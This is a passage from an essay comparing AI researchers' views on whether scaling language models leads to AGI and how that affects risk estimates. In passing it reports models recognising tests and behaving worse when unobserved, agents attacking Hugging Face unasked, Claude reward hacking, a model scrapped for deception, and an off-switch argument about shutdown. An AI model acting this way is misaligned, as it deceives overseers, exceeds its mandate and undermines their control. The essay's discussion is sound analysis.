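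Amodei's spending also gives some indication of how firmly he holds his early dates, since he hasn't staked Anthropic's survival on them. He told Patel that if he bought a trillion dollars' worth of computing power a year, starting at the end of 2027, and revenue came to only $800 billion, Anthropic would go bankrupt, so he is buying less. He attributes this to doubt about how quickly customers will adopt AI, and says he has little doubt about the technology.

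Hinton is a useful comparison with Amodei because he left Google before he spoke out about the dangers of AI. He reached similar conclusions without a company to promote, so an interest in selling AI can't be the only thing that leads researchers to them. But he is one person, and he is famous partly because he changed his mind. He was also an early investor in Cohere, which builds language models, and anyone who has spent a career on neural networks has a reason to think they matter. His agreement with Amodei doesn't show that either is right, or that running an AI company hasn't affected Amodei's judgement.

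Amodei gives a much shorter timeline than Hinton, as the critics would predict. He expects powerful AI in one to three years, while Hinton expects AGI in five to 20. Amodei may be exaggerating, or he may know more, since he sees models before the public does. Hinton also gave his range six months earlier, and AGI may not mean the same thing as powerful AI.

### High expectations without much fear

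Some researchers expect current methods to go far but are much less worried. The founders of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning was about to repeat GPT-3's success. They expected general abilities to follow once companies trained models on thousands of varied tasks, which is very close to Amodei's view. But later that year they dismissed the case for near-certain extinction as a story that no evidence could disprove. Two of them had also told Patel that AGI was probably decades away, which would leave much more time to deal with any problems. Their business depends on AI companies buying more training environments, so a commercial interest in AI can accompany reassurance about its risks as easily as alarm.

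In *AI is easy to control* (2023), the researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 percent. They argued that developers can inspect and change every connection in a network and test it as often as they like, which nobody can do with a human being. They also expected models to learn human values early, from human text. The essay doesn't depend on a particular forecast about scaling, but its argument applies best if advanced AI is trained roughly as today's models are. Amodei expects that it will be, but he is more worried about the result. Repeated tests are less reassuring if a model can tell when it is being tested, and he reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes could. He also reports that another model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal state to make it believe it wasn't being tested.

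Ray Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that AI will reach human level by 2029, a forecast he bases on the falling price of computing power. He discusses the dangers in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) but is optimistic overall, largely because he expects people to merge with AI, which would leave no clear line between the machines and the people they might threaten. His optimism therefore depends on a second technology, a close connection between brains and computers, arriving in time.

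The studies described above give only a rough range for how common this combination of views is. In Field's interviews, 12 people expected scaling trends to lead all the way to AI that matches human AI researchers, and at least seven of them must have listed automated research among the most severe risks. In the forecasting survey that Epoch AI reviewed, somewhere between about half and all of the people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 must have put the risk of an extremely bad outcome above 10 percent.

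## Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who think language models are the wrong route

Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton both think language models are the wrong route to human-level AI, and both have started companies to build something else. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and is the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried about AI, as Forlini (2026) notes in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson* and won the 2024 award, expects AI to succeed humanity and encourages people to feel good about it.

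### Errors that build up word by word

LeCun gave much of his case in March 2024, when he was still at Meta, in an interview for the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). A language model works out a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Each pick carries some risk of leaving the set of reasonable answers, and LeCun argued that these risks compound. If every token has the same probability *e* of going wrong, and errors are independent and permanent, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right is

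P = (1 − e)^n

At an error rate of 1 percent per step, a 100-step answer is right about 37 percent of the time (0.99^100), and a 1,000-step answer is right about once in 23,000 attempts. In posts reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun acknowledged that training can reduce the error rate but said it can't remove the problem.

The arithmetic is correct, so the dispute is about the assumptions. Miranda (2026) lists three in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption".

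Recovery probably matters most. Suppose a model still goes wrong at 1 percent of steps, but once off track it has a 20 percent chance at each step of noticing and getting back. The chance that it is on track then settles at

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) ≈ 0.95

however long the answer gets. One contributor to *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a forum discussion, pointed out that models already do this when they reason in writing. They reach a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it.

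An outside checker helps even more. Miranda's example is Lean, a program that accepts or rejects each step of a mathematical proof. If a model gets a 100-step proof right 37 percent of the time, ten independent attempts will include at least one correct proof about 99 percent of the time, and checking them with Lean will show which are correct.

The 12-hour time horizon of the best models is hard to reconcile with LeCun's formula. If a 12-hour task takes 100,000 tokens, the formula implies that a model succeeding half the time makes only about seven errors per million tokens. It is more plausible that the models make many more errors than that and fix most of them. AI's solutions to open mathematical problems also suggest that models correct their errors, since a single uncorrected error can ruin a proof.

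LeCun was still right that models are less reliable on longer tasks. If a model failed at a constant rate per hour and completed 12-hour tasks 50 percent of the time, it would complete 3.9-hour tasks 80 percent of the time (12 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). METR's 80 percent figure for the Mythos preview, 3.1 hours, is fairly close, though the 12-hour figure may be for another model. But the growth in time horizons suggests that the error rate has been falling, and if it keeps falling, the formula sets no limit on task length.

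### What text leaves out

LeCun's second argument concerns data. In 2024 he put the text used to train a large model at 2 × 10^13 bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimated that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10^7 ≈ 10^15 bytes

That is about 50 times as much as the text. He concluded that people learn most of what they know by observing the world and acting in it.

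According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, LeCun now estimates that the public text on the internet comes to about 10^14 bytes and that a child's visual cortex receives about the same amount in four years. Since the earlier 50-fold gap is gone, his argument is now about the kind of data rather than the quantity.

Fridman objected that language is compressed, so each byte of text may hold more knowledge than a byte of video. LeCun agreed that language is compressed but thought this made text worse to learn from, because a system that learns by prediction needs redundancy. He added that people rarely write down what everyone learned as a baby. Fridman thought a model could still infer much of it, for instance from jokes about dropped cups, and comparing the number of bytes in text and video can't show whether he is right.

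His third argument was that language models "certainly can't plan". They use the same amount of computation on every token, whether the question is easy or impossible, while a person thinks longer about a hard problem. LeCun expected systems that plan their answers to appear within a few years, but with a blueprint "extremely different" from that of language models. His prediction of a different blueprint looks wrong for work in language and mathematics, because the reasoning models that followed still write one token at a time and use more computation on hard problems by writing more tokens before answering.

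LeCun's recent version of the argument is narrower, and language models' success in mathematics doesn't refute it. *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that he said in Seoul in October 2026 that language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, and that most of the real world is much harder to predict. He pointed out that nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, while a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice.

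### Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun wants machines to have a world model, which predicts what will happen next given an estimate of the current situation and a possible action. A machine with a good world model can simulate many plans and choose the best. Engineers have planned rocket trajectories this way since the 1960s, but they write the model's equations themselves. LeCun wants the machine to learn its model, mostly from video.

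A text model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody knows how to properly assign one to every possible frame of video. When a camera pans around a room, no system can predict the texture of the carpet. LeCun said he and his colleagues spent about ten years training systems to fill in missing pixels, and the systems never learned good representations.

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. During training, an encoder network turns a whole video into a list of numbers that represents it, and a nearly identical encoder does the same for a copy with parts missing. A third network, the predictor, estimates the first representation from the second. Because the system doesn't have to reproduce the pixels, the encoders can drop details such as fluttering leaves and keep what is predictable, such as the path of a car. For planning,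 the predictor also receives an action, such as turning the steering wheel by 10 degrees.

One difficulty is collapse, in which the encoders give the same output for every video, so every prediction is perfect but the system learns nothing. Researchers have several tricks to prevent this. LeCun also described the problem of hierarchical planning. Someone travelling from New York to Paris has to reach the airport, which requires finding a taxi, which requires standing up from a chair. Nobody knows how to train a machine to learn such levels of planning for itself.

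LeCun's company, AMI Labs, had raised $1.03 billion by March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). That month he and four co-authors released *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), a JEPA that learns directly from pixels and is meant to train stably. In November, NYU's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) described work he co-authored on a world model that adjusts while planning, for example when an object weighs less than expected. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that May preprints from his circle supported the approach but found current models brittle. In September a vice-president of AMI Labs said it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). This early research doesn't yet show that JEPA can do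 what language models can't.

World Labs, a competitor, has taken the opposite approach. Its *Atlas* (2026) generates up to a minute of video that stays consistent in three dimensions, and the company says it improves with more computing power. LeCun thinks generative models can't work in the real world because they have to invent details they can't predict. A convincing video could contain many invented details, so a better test would be how well each kind of model helps a robot plan.

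### Why LeCun isn't worried

LeCun told Forlini that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and that he has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with rogue agents. He said the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. Amodei had stressed that nobody asked for the attack. Both could be right if the agents pursued an assigned task in a way nobody intended. Conitzer and Russell describe this as the King Midas problem, and a better sandbox would contain it without solving it.

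Part of LeCun's confidence depends on architecture. He told MIT Technology Review that human-level AI will come, but won't be built on language models or arrive within two years. He doesn't think language models are inherently safe. He told Fridman that they "are not controllable", and at Brown University (2026) he said that producing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous". If he is wrong about how far language models can go, his views imply that people will have very capable systems that they can't control.

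LeCun wants to replace language models with "objective-driven" AI. Such a system would use its world model to find the plan that best achieves its goal, while respecting guardrails such as obeying people unless this would hurt someone. Language models learn good behaviour through extra training, which an unusual prompt can defeat. In LeCun's design the guardrails would be part of the calculation that chooses every action, so he calls it safe "by design not by fine-tuning" (Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*).

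His other reasons would apply to any architecture. He expects progress to be gradual, with machines as smart as a cat before machines as smart as a person, which would give developers time to correct their guardrails. If one system goes rogue, he expects well-behaved ones to stop it. He also thinks a desire to dominate has to be built in. Chimpanzees have it, he says, but orangutans don't, although they are nearly as smart as we are. In 2024, he worried most that a few companies would control everyone's information.

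Critics can accept all of LeCun's technical arguments and still reject his reassurance about risk. The instrumental convergence argument requires only that a machine have an ordinary goal, not a desire to dominate. Well-behaved machines can police the others only if someone has already worked out how to make machines behave well.

Designing the guardrails is still an unsolved problem. LeCun agreed that it is not "a simple problem" and expects to get some of them wrong at first. Mistakes in a guardrail are more serious with a planner, because it searches for any plan that scores well, including one that satisfies the guardrail's wording but defeats its purpose. The guardrail also has to work on the machine's learned representations. Nobody has shown how to express "don't hurt people" in those terms, and an encoder that learns to ignore unpredictable details might ignore one that matters for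 safety.

LeCun compares making AI safe to making jet engines extremely reliable, which engineers did over decades without any general theory of safety. He finds it "ridiculous" to think that a slight mistake would kill everyone. The comparison is persuasive for machines that people can inspect and repair after a failure, but less so for a system that can plan ways to avoid being repaired.

It also assumes there will be enough time. In 2024 LeCun thought human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer, but according to *Steering the future of AI*, Digital Watch's summary of one of his talks, he hopes for it within five to ten years. If AMI Labs succeeds in building systems that have persistent memory, understand the world and can plan, they will lack the limits that make language models seem unthreatening to him, and the better architecture will have brought the danger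 closer.

### Sutton's case for learning from experience

Sutton's main objection is that language models imitate people. He told Patel in their September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, that a language model predicts what a person would say, whereas a model of the world would predict what will happen. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and he doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal because it changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, he argued, there is no right thing to say, so the model has nothing to learn from when it generates text.

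Sutton wants agents that learn throughout their lives from a stream of sensations, actions and rewards. Such an agent tries something, observes the result and changes if the result differs from its prediction. Released language models can take in new information during a conversation, but "their weights never change", he said in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026). He thinks the world is far too big for any training set to prepare an agent for the particular people and problems it will meet.

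Patel argued that reinforcement learning had already given language models a goal, such as solving Olympiad problems. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because a machine can compute the consequences of each step from known rules, but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world. LeCun gives a similar explanation for why language models do well at mathematics.

They also disagreed about how children learn. Patel thought they learn a great deal by imitation, while Sutton thought they learn by trying things, as squirrels do. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that Arctic hunters have to copy their elders because nobody could work out alone how to catch a seal and prepare it safely. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a small addition to trial-and-error learning. But most of what people want from AI, such as medicine and engineering, depends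 on knowledge that people passed on to one another.

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which Sutton calls "totally curable". He proposes giving each connection in the network its own learning rate, so that most connections barely change when the network learns something new. He would also keep adding units with random connections to maintain the network's capacity to learn. Javed said developers couldn't apply this to an existing model and would have to train one from scratch.

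One contributor to *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* replied that the language model may not need to keep learning if the larger system around it does. Javed also acknowledged that the company Cursor already updates its code-completion model with user data, though in large batches pooled from many people.

### How the author of "The Bitter Lesson" can doubt the largest models

Sutton thinks language models both follow his lesson and go against it. They gain ability from huge amounts of computing power, as he recommended, but they get their knowledge from human writing, and the internet contains a limited amount of it. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models, just as AlphaZero taught itself Go and overtook AlphaGo, which had drawn on human knowledge.

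Patel asked why a language model couldn't be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton agreed that nothing rules this out in principle, but said that "in practice, it has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that this is because researchers get locked into methods based on human knowledge.

Companies have since had success adding much more reinforcement learning to language models, roughly as Patel suggested. During this training, a model learns from the consequences of its attempts, so Sutton's complaint about imitation now applies to only part of how these systems are built. His complaint that they stop learning after release still mostly holds.

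In the Sequoia interview, Sutton called language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" that covers perhaps a quarter of intelligence. He had told Patel that the bitter lesson describes 70 years of history and might not hold for the next 70.

### Succession

Sutton gave Patel four reasons for thinking that digital intelligence or technologically augmented humans will inevitably succeed humanity. No government or organisation speaks for everyone, and people don't agree on how to run the world. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. They won't stop at the human level. And over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

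None of these steps involves language models. If Sutton is right that they are the wrong route, succession may take longer, but his conclusion stays the same. His first step is weaker than it looks, because countries have banned biological weapons without agreeing on how to run the world.

Sutton sees the change as a great stage in the history of the universe, after stars, planets and life. He thinks people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. He doesn't promise that it will go well, but he thinks humanity's record is poor enough that people should be open to change. When a Sequoia interviewer asked whether humans would become irrelevant, he said, "I don't think that's true at all."

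Patel accepted all four steps but wasn't reassured. He said that a future generation of Nazis would be human too, and nobody should be comfortable handing them power. He suggested giving AI good values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton doubted that there are universal values and warned against feeling entitled to control the future, though he agreed that change should be voluntary. Voluntary change is hard to reconcile with the claim that succession is inevitable, since people who object could not refuse.

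Oak Lab's agents could also be harder to make safe than language models. Developers can test a language model and then release the same weights, but an agent that keeps learning may behave differently a month after its test. Sutton calls keeping such a mind coherent his biggest ambition. He also expects AIs to send out copies of themselves to learn new things and bring back what they learn. Hinton had described this kind of sharing as one of digital intelligence's great advantages, but Sutton warns that what the copies bring back could contain viruses or hidden goals, and that for the AI absorbing it, "It could be your destruction."

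Someone with Sutton's views could give a high probability on the AI Impacts question about extinction or permanent disempowerment and still rate the long-run effect of advanced AI as good.

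## Ilya Sutskever, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who doubt that scaling is enough and still fear advanced AI

In May 2023 Ilya Sutskever, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio joined hundreds of other prominent people in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Like LeCun, all three have also said that today's methods lack something important, but they are more worried than he is about the risks of AI.

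### Sutskever and the missing ingredient

Few people did more than Sutskever to start the rush to scale. He co-wrote AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that showed what large neural networks could do on graphics chips, and was chief scientist of OpenAI while it built the GPT models. His work on a 2014 paper about translating text with neural networks rested on the belief that, with a big enough network and dataset, "success is guaranteed", according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*.

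That paper won an award at the NeurIPS conference ten years later. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development* (2024) dates Sutskever's acceptance talk to December 13, 2024. In the talk, he said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet, and he compared its text to a fossil fuel.

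Sutskever's argument was about the supply of training data, not a flaw in neural networks. He was sure that superintelligence would come, though he wouldn't say how or when. He expected it to learn from little data and to be far less predictable than existing models. That autumn he had told Reuters that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever" (quoted in *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall*).

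In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Most people would expect a better career from a student who did well after only 100 hours of practice. He suspected that companies make the problem worse by designing reinforcement learning tasks with benchmarks in mind. That could explain why a model that excels on hard tests can fix a bug, introduce another, and then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

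Amodei attributes people's faster learning largely to evolution. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. He reasons that if people still learn these subjects from few examples, they must have a better way of learning in general. This argument is good but not conclusive, because mathematics may draw on older abilities such as language and a sense of space. Sutskever also acknowledges that neurons may do more computation than researchers assume, which would make the gap harder to close.

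Sutskever discussed one possible improvement at length, the value function. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it gets a grade, and that one grade is then used to train every step. A value function estimates along the way how well things are going, as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that she has blundered. Emotions may do this job in people. Sutskever had read about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage and then took hours to choose his socks. But he thinks a value function would only make learning faster, so it isn't what's missing. He has ideas about what is missing but said he couldn't discuss them.

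Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years, and thought another age of research was beginning. He didn't believe a hundred times more scale would transform AI. He said current methods would "go some distance and then peter out".

Three days later he softened this on X, saying that scaling would keep bringing improvements and wouldn't stall, but that "something important" would still be missing, The Decoder reported. That claim is much harder to test, because it is consistent with almost any advance short of a machine that learns as a person does. The first student in his comparison would have known all the old techniques and been of little use on an unsolved problem. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 count against that comparison, but they don't show that models now learn from as few examples as people do.

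### Why he is still afraid

Sutskever expected a system that learns as well as a person, and then surpasses people, within five to 20 years. He imagined something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel pointed out that if copies of it learned every job at once and pooled what they learned, the result would be superintelligent even if it never redesigned itself. Sutskever agreed that very rapid economic growth was possible. He said of AGI that "the whole problem is the power" when asked how to make this go well.

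The ability that Sutskever thinks today's models lack would make AI much more dangerous, and his company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), is trying to supply it. He argues that it might also make AI safer. He suggests that a model's grasp of human values, and its pursuit of them, are fragile for the same reason as its other skills, which is that they generalise unreliably. Better generalisation might therefore help with both, though he says the question can't be answered for now. But a model that learns quickly could also understand what people value without pursuing it.

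Sutskever proposed building AI that cares about all sentient life, which he thought might be easier than building AI that cares only about people, because the AI would be sentient too. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, and Sutskever conceded that sentience might not be the best criterion. He also proposed capping the power of the strongest systems, though he wasn't sure how.

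A year later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, at Sutskever's old company, wanted laboratories to agree on such limits and to require safeguards before each step up. Sutskever had predicted that companies would become "much more paranoid" once AI began to feel powerful. This proposal and Amodei's call to slow down make his forecast look accurate.

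Sutskever has said little in public since the interview. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI. According to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, he said the superalignment team he had helped lead, which worked on the safety of future models, had been doing the company's most important work "for the long term". The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports his view that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI.

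In July NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in SSI and a tenfold increase in SSI's computing power. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said. He seems to have believed in scale all along and doubted only what everyone was scaling. He had told Patel that building the best system needs the largest computers but that new ideas don't. AlexNet used two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64.

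Outsiders can't yet judge whether he has found something better. SSI had raised more than $7 billion by then without releasing a notable model or paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported an investor's claim that the first model was days away, and rumours that it could update its own weights as it read. No release seems to have followed. Sutskever also has a commercial interest in saying that his rivals' method is incomplete and that superintelligence needs unusual care, because SSI's appeal to investors rests on both claims.

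### Russell and badly specified goals

Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, is blunter about both scaling and risk. "I've never really bought into this scaling argument", he said in February 2026, according to *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*. In a podcast that month he said that AGI was several major breakthroughs away, according to the summary in Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026). Whitworth (2025) interviewed him in December 2025 for *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, which presented him as believing that disaster is inevitable without regulation. In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive. "I think it's about time," Russell told The Information for *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

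Russell's best-known remark on scaling dates from March 2025, when the AAAI report came out. In a comment quoted in TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute*, he said the vast investments in scaling, "unaccompanied by any comparable efforts to understand what was ...", had always seemed to him misplaced. He also told Live Science that the gains since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive". "Expensive" is still fair, but "incremental" looks wrong after later progress. His complaint about the lack of understanding applies whether or not scaling works, and it becomes more serious if scaling works well.

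Russell feared advanced AI before the technology he doubts existed. In 2014, three years before the transformer, he joined Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark in warning of machines "out-inventing human researchers, out-manipulating human leaders", according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. The same year, he put his argument in mathematical terms in a comment on the website Edge. If a system optimises something that involves *n* variables, but its goal depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those.

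A toy example shows how this works. Say that people value two things, *x* and *y*, which compete for 100 units of resources:

V = √x + √y, where x + y = 100

At the start *x* is 20 and *y* is 80, so V is about 13.4. Someone tells a machine to increase *x* but forgets to mention *y*. A weak machine raises *x* to 50, and V rises to 14.1. A more capable machine keeps going until *x* is 100 and *y* is zero, and V falls to 10, below where it started.

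The example requires only an incomplete goal and a machine good enough at pursuing it, so Russell can doubt every current method without weakening his argument. The damage also grows with the machine's ability, so early success with a weak system is poor evidence that a stronger one will be safe.

The argument applies less directly to language models than to a classic planner, because nobody writes down a language model's goal as a formula. Amodei rejects the picture of AI as a single-minded optimiser for roughly this reason. Reinforcement learning does train a model to raise a score, though, and when Claude cheated in Anthropic's experiment, it was raising a score that left out part of what its developers wanted.

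Russell's remedy doesn't depend on architecture either. He wants machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. Suppose such a machine estimates that an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. The expected value is 2 if it acts and 0 if it switches itself off. If it lets the owner decide, and she knows which case is true and switches it off in the bad one, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The machine therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch. That reason disappears if the machine becomes certain, and weakens if the owner often judges badly. It is also unclear how developers could give this uncertainty to a network whose goals they can shape only indirectly.

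### Bengio and the range of futures to 2030

Bengio most recently chaired the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, which doesn't necessarily represent his own views. Bengio and colleagues consider three courses plausible up to 2030. Progress could slow or level off (for instance, because data or energy runs short), continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically (for instance, if AI systems begin to speed up AI research). They call current trends consistent with continued improvement but don't say which course is most likely. Developers are betting on computing power and have planned hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of data centres.

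That range is wide because experts disagree. More than 100 of them guided the work, and its senior advisers include Hinton and Russell, who probably disagree about how far present methods can go. Progress since then has been closer to the faster scenarios. In February Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May METR had measured an 80 percent success rate on tasks that take a person 3.1 hours. METR later estimated that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research, as one would expect early in an acceleration. But a shortage of energy or data could still slow progress within four years.

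Bengio came to this uncertainty after starting as a sceptic. In a keynote at NeurIPS in December 2019, he argued that deep learning had mastered fast, intuitive judgement, which psychologists call System 1, but lacked the slow, deliberate reasoning of System 2. He said it also handled cause and effect poorly, as well as situations unlike its training data. He wanted to add these abilities to neural networks rather than replace them. ChatGPT changed his mind about how long that would take. In March 2023 he signed the letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and in July he told the US Senate that human-level AI, once thought to be decades or even centuries away, might be only years or decades away. He worried most that it might arrive in less than five years, because preparing for it could take longer.

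He therefore treats uncertainty about timing as a reason to act, since people who don't know when a danger will arrive have to allow for its arriving early. Progress in his own field gives this argument some support. Within about five years, reasoning models narrowed a gap he had considered fundamental by acquiring a good deal of the deliberate reasoning he found missing. They did so by writing out their steps, without the new designs he had been exploring.

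Bengio's own report includes the case against acting early as one side of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too soon may entrench measures that don't work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Uncertainty therefore supports steps that would be useful on any timetable, such as better tests and the ability to stop a training run, more clearly than it supports strict rules designed around one kind of model.

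### Hassabis and Marcus

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also signed the 2023 statement, but his doubts about scaling are much milder. As quoted in _AGI, ASI, A*I_ (2026), he said that DeepMind puts half of its effort into scaling and half into new ideas, and he bet that AGI would need both. In December 2025 he said that developers must push current methods as far as they can, because these will be at least a key part of AGI and might be all of it, though he suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be necessary. Branwen had attributed much the same view to DeepMind in 2020. This position is easier for a laboratory that can afford both, and it has a good record. _AGI, ASI, A*I_ raises the question of where AI would be if researchers had decided three years earlier that scaling was enough, since reasoning models and tool use came later.

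Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, doubts scaling more than any of them and worries about different things. In July 2025 he dismissed Eric Schmidt's forecast about mathematics, and he turned out to be wrong. That February, he had argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) that the industry had spent about half a trillion dollars on an unlikely premise and that "pure scaling" had failed to produce AGI. This narrower claim has held up better, because companies changed their methods. In a March 2023 essay, he distinguished AI risk from AGI risk. He wrote that a mediocre system can do great harm if it is unreliable and widely used, and that criminals don't need a brilliant system to help them. He sees the technology's failings as a large part of the danger. If he has underrated its abilities, he has probably also underrated how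 much it could be misused.

### Whether they warn too much

Critics can fairly ask whether Sutskever and Russell can consistently doubt scaling and fear advanced AI. If today's models lack something essential, nobody knows how to build the machine they fear, and warnings about it seem urgent because of chatbots that supposedly can't become it. Sutskever told Patel that they were discussing "systems that don't exist, that we don't know how to build". The objection is stronger against Russell, because within about three months he described the industry both as stuck with an impoverished method and as racing towards disaster, and a stuck industry wouldn't be moving very fast.

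The three can consistently doubt that scaling is enough to produce advanced AI and fear what that AI could do once it is built. But the urgency of the risk depends on when it arrives. Sutskever's range is five to 20 years. If every year in that range is equally likely and adequate safeguards take ten years to develop, starting work now leaves a one in three chance that the AI arrives first. Starting five years late raises the chance to two in three. On the same assumptions, someone whose doubts led to a range of 15 to 30 years could wait those five years without adding to the risk. Sutskever's dates are therefore early enough to justify his concern. The need for "several major breakthroughs" doesn't tell us when advanced AI will arrive, so Russell's urgency needs some further support.

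Russell usually draws on the history of physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and within a day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that a breakthrough can come without warning, but not that one is likely. Researchers have worked on fusion power since the 1950s, with plenty of money and talent, and still have no commercial reactor. Sutskever's point about AlexNet's two chips may be more useful to Russell, because it implies that the missing idea could first work on a small scale, where nobody outside would notice it.

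The scrapped OpenAI model also supports Russell's argument, since it was built with methods he considers inadequate and was already deceiving people in tests. It is weaker evidence of catastrophic risk, because OpenAI caught the problem before release.

The objection is weaker against a claim about probabilities than against people who talk as if disaster were both certain and close. In November 2026 Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project on Patel's podcast, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. They agreed that the difference hardly mattered for what to do now, because society needs a plan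 at either probability and doesn't have one.

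## How beliefs about architectural limits bear on beliefs about risk

People who conclude from the limits of today's models that AI isn't very dangerous usually leave part of their argument unstated. Written out in full, it has three premises:

- Current methods cannot reach AGI.
- No other method will reach it soon.
- Serious danger requires AGI.

Three premises together imply that serious danger isn't close: current methods can't reach AGI, no other method will reach it soon, and only AGI could do enormous damage. The conclusion depends on all three. If current methods can reach AGI, the danger could arrive with the next few models. If they can't but another method soon will, the danger is still close. And if AI can do enormous damage without being AGI, the danger could come before AGI does.

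Critics dispute different parts of the argument. Amodei and Hinton expect current methods to go far enough. Sutskever doubts they will, but he is trying to build an alternative and expects it within 20 years. Marcus thinks mediocre AI can do great harm. LeCun hopes to reach human-level AI within five to ten years by his own method, so although he seems to make the whole argument, his calm must come mostly from his belief that people will be able to control such machines.

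### An example with numbers

Suppose that three researchers, Anna, Ben and Carla, all see a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2050, and none if it doesn't. They disagree only about how likely it is to arrive. Let *s* be the probability that scaling gets there by 2050, *a* the probability that some other method does if scaling fails, and *d* the danger if AGI comes. The total risk is

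R = (s + (1 − s) × a) × d

For Ben, this is (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6) × 0.1 = 0.064, or 6.4 percent.

| | Scaling reaches AGI | Another method does, if scaling fails | AGI by either route | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 25% | 85% | 8.5% |
| Ben | 10% | 60% | 64% | 6.4% |
| Carla | 10% | 5% | 14.5% | about 1.5% |

Anna and Ben disagree almost completely about scaling, yet Ben's estimate of the risk is only a quarter lower than Anna's. A survey about scaling alone would put Ben and Carla in the same group because they agree exactly on it, but Ben's estimate of the risk is more than four times Carla's.

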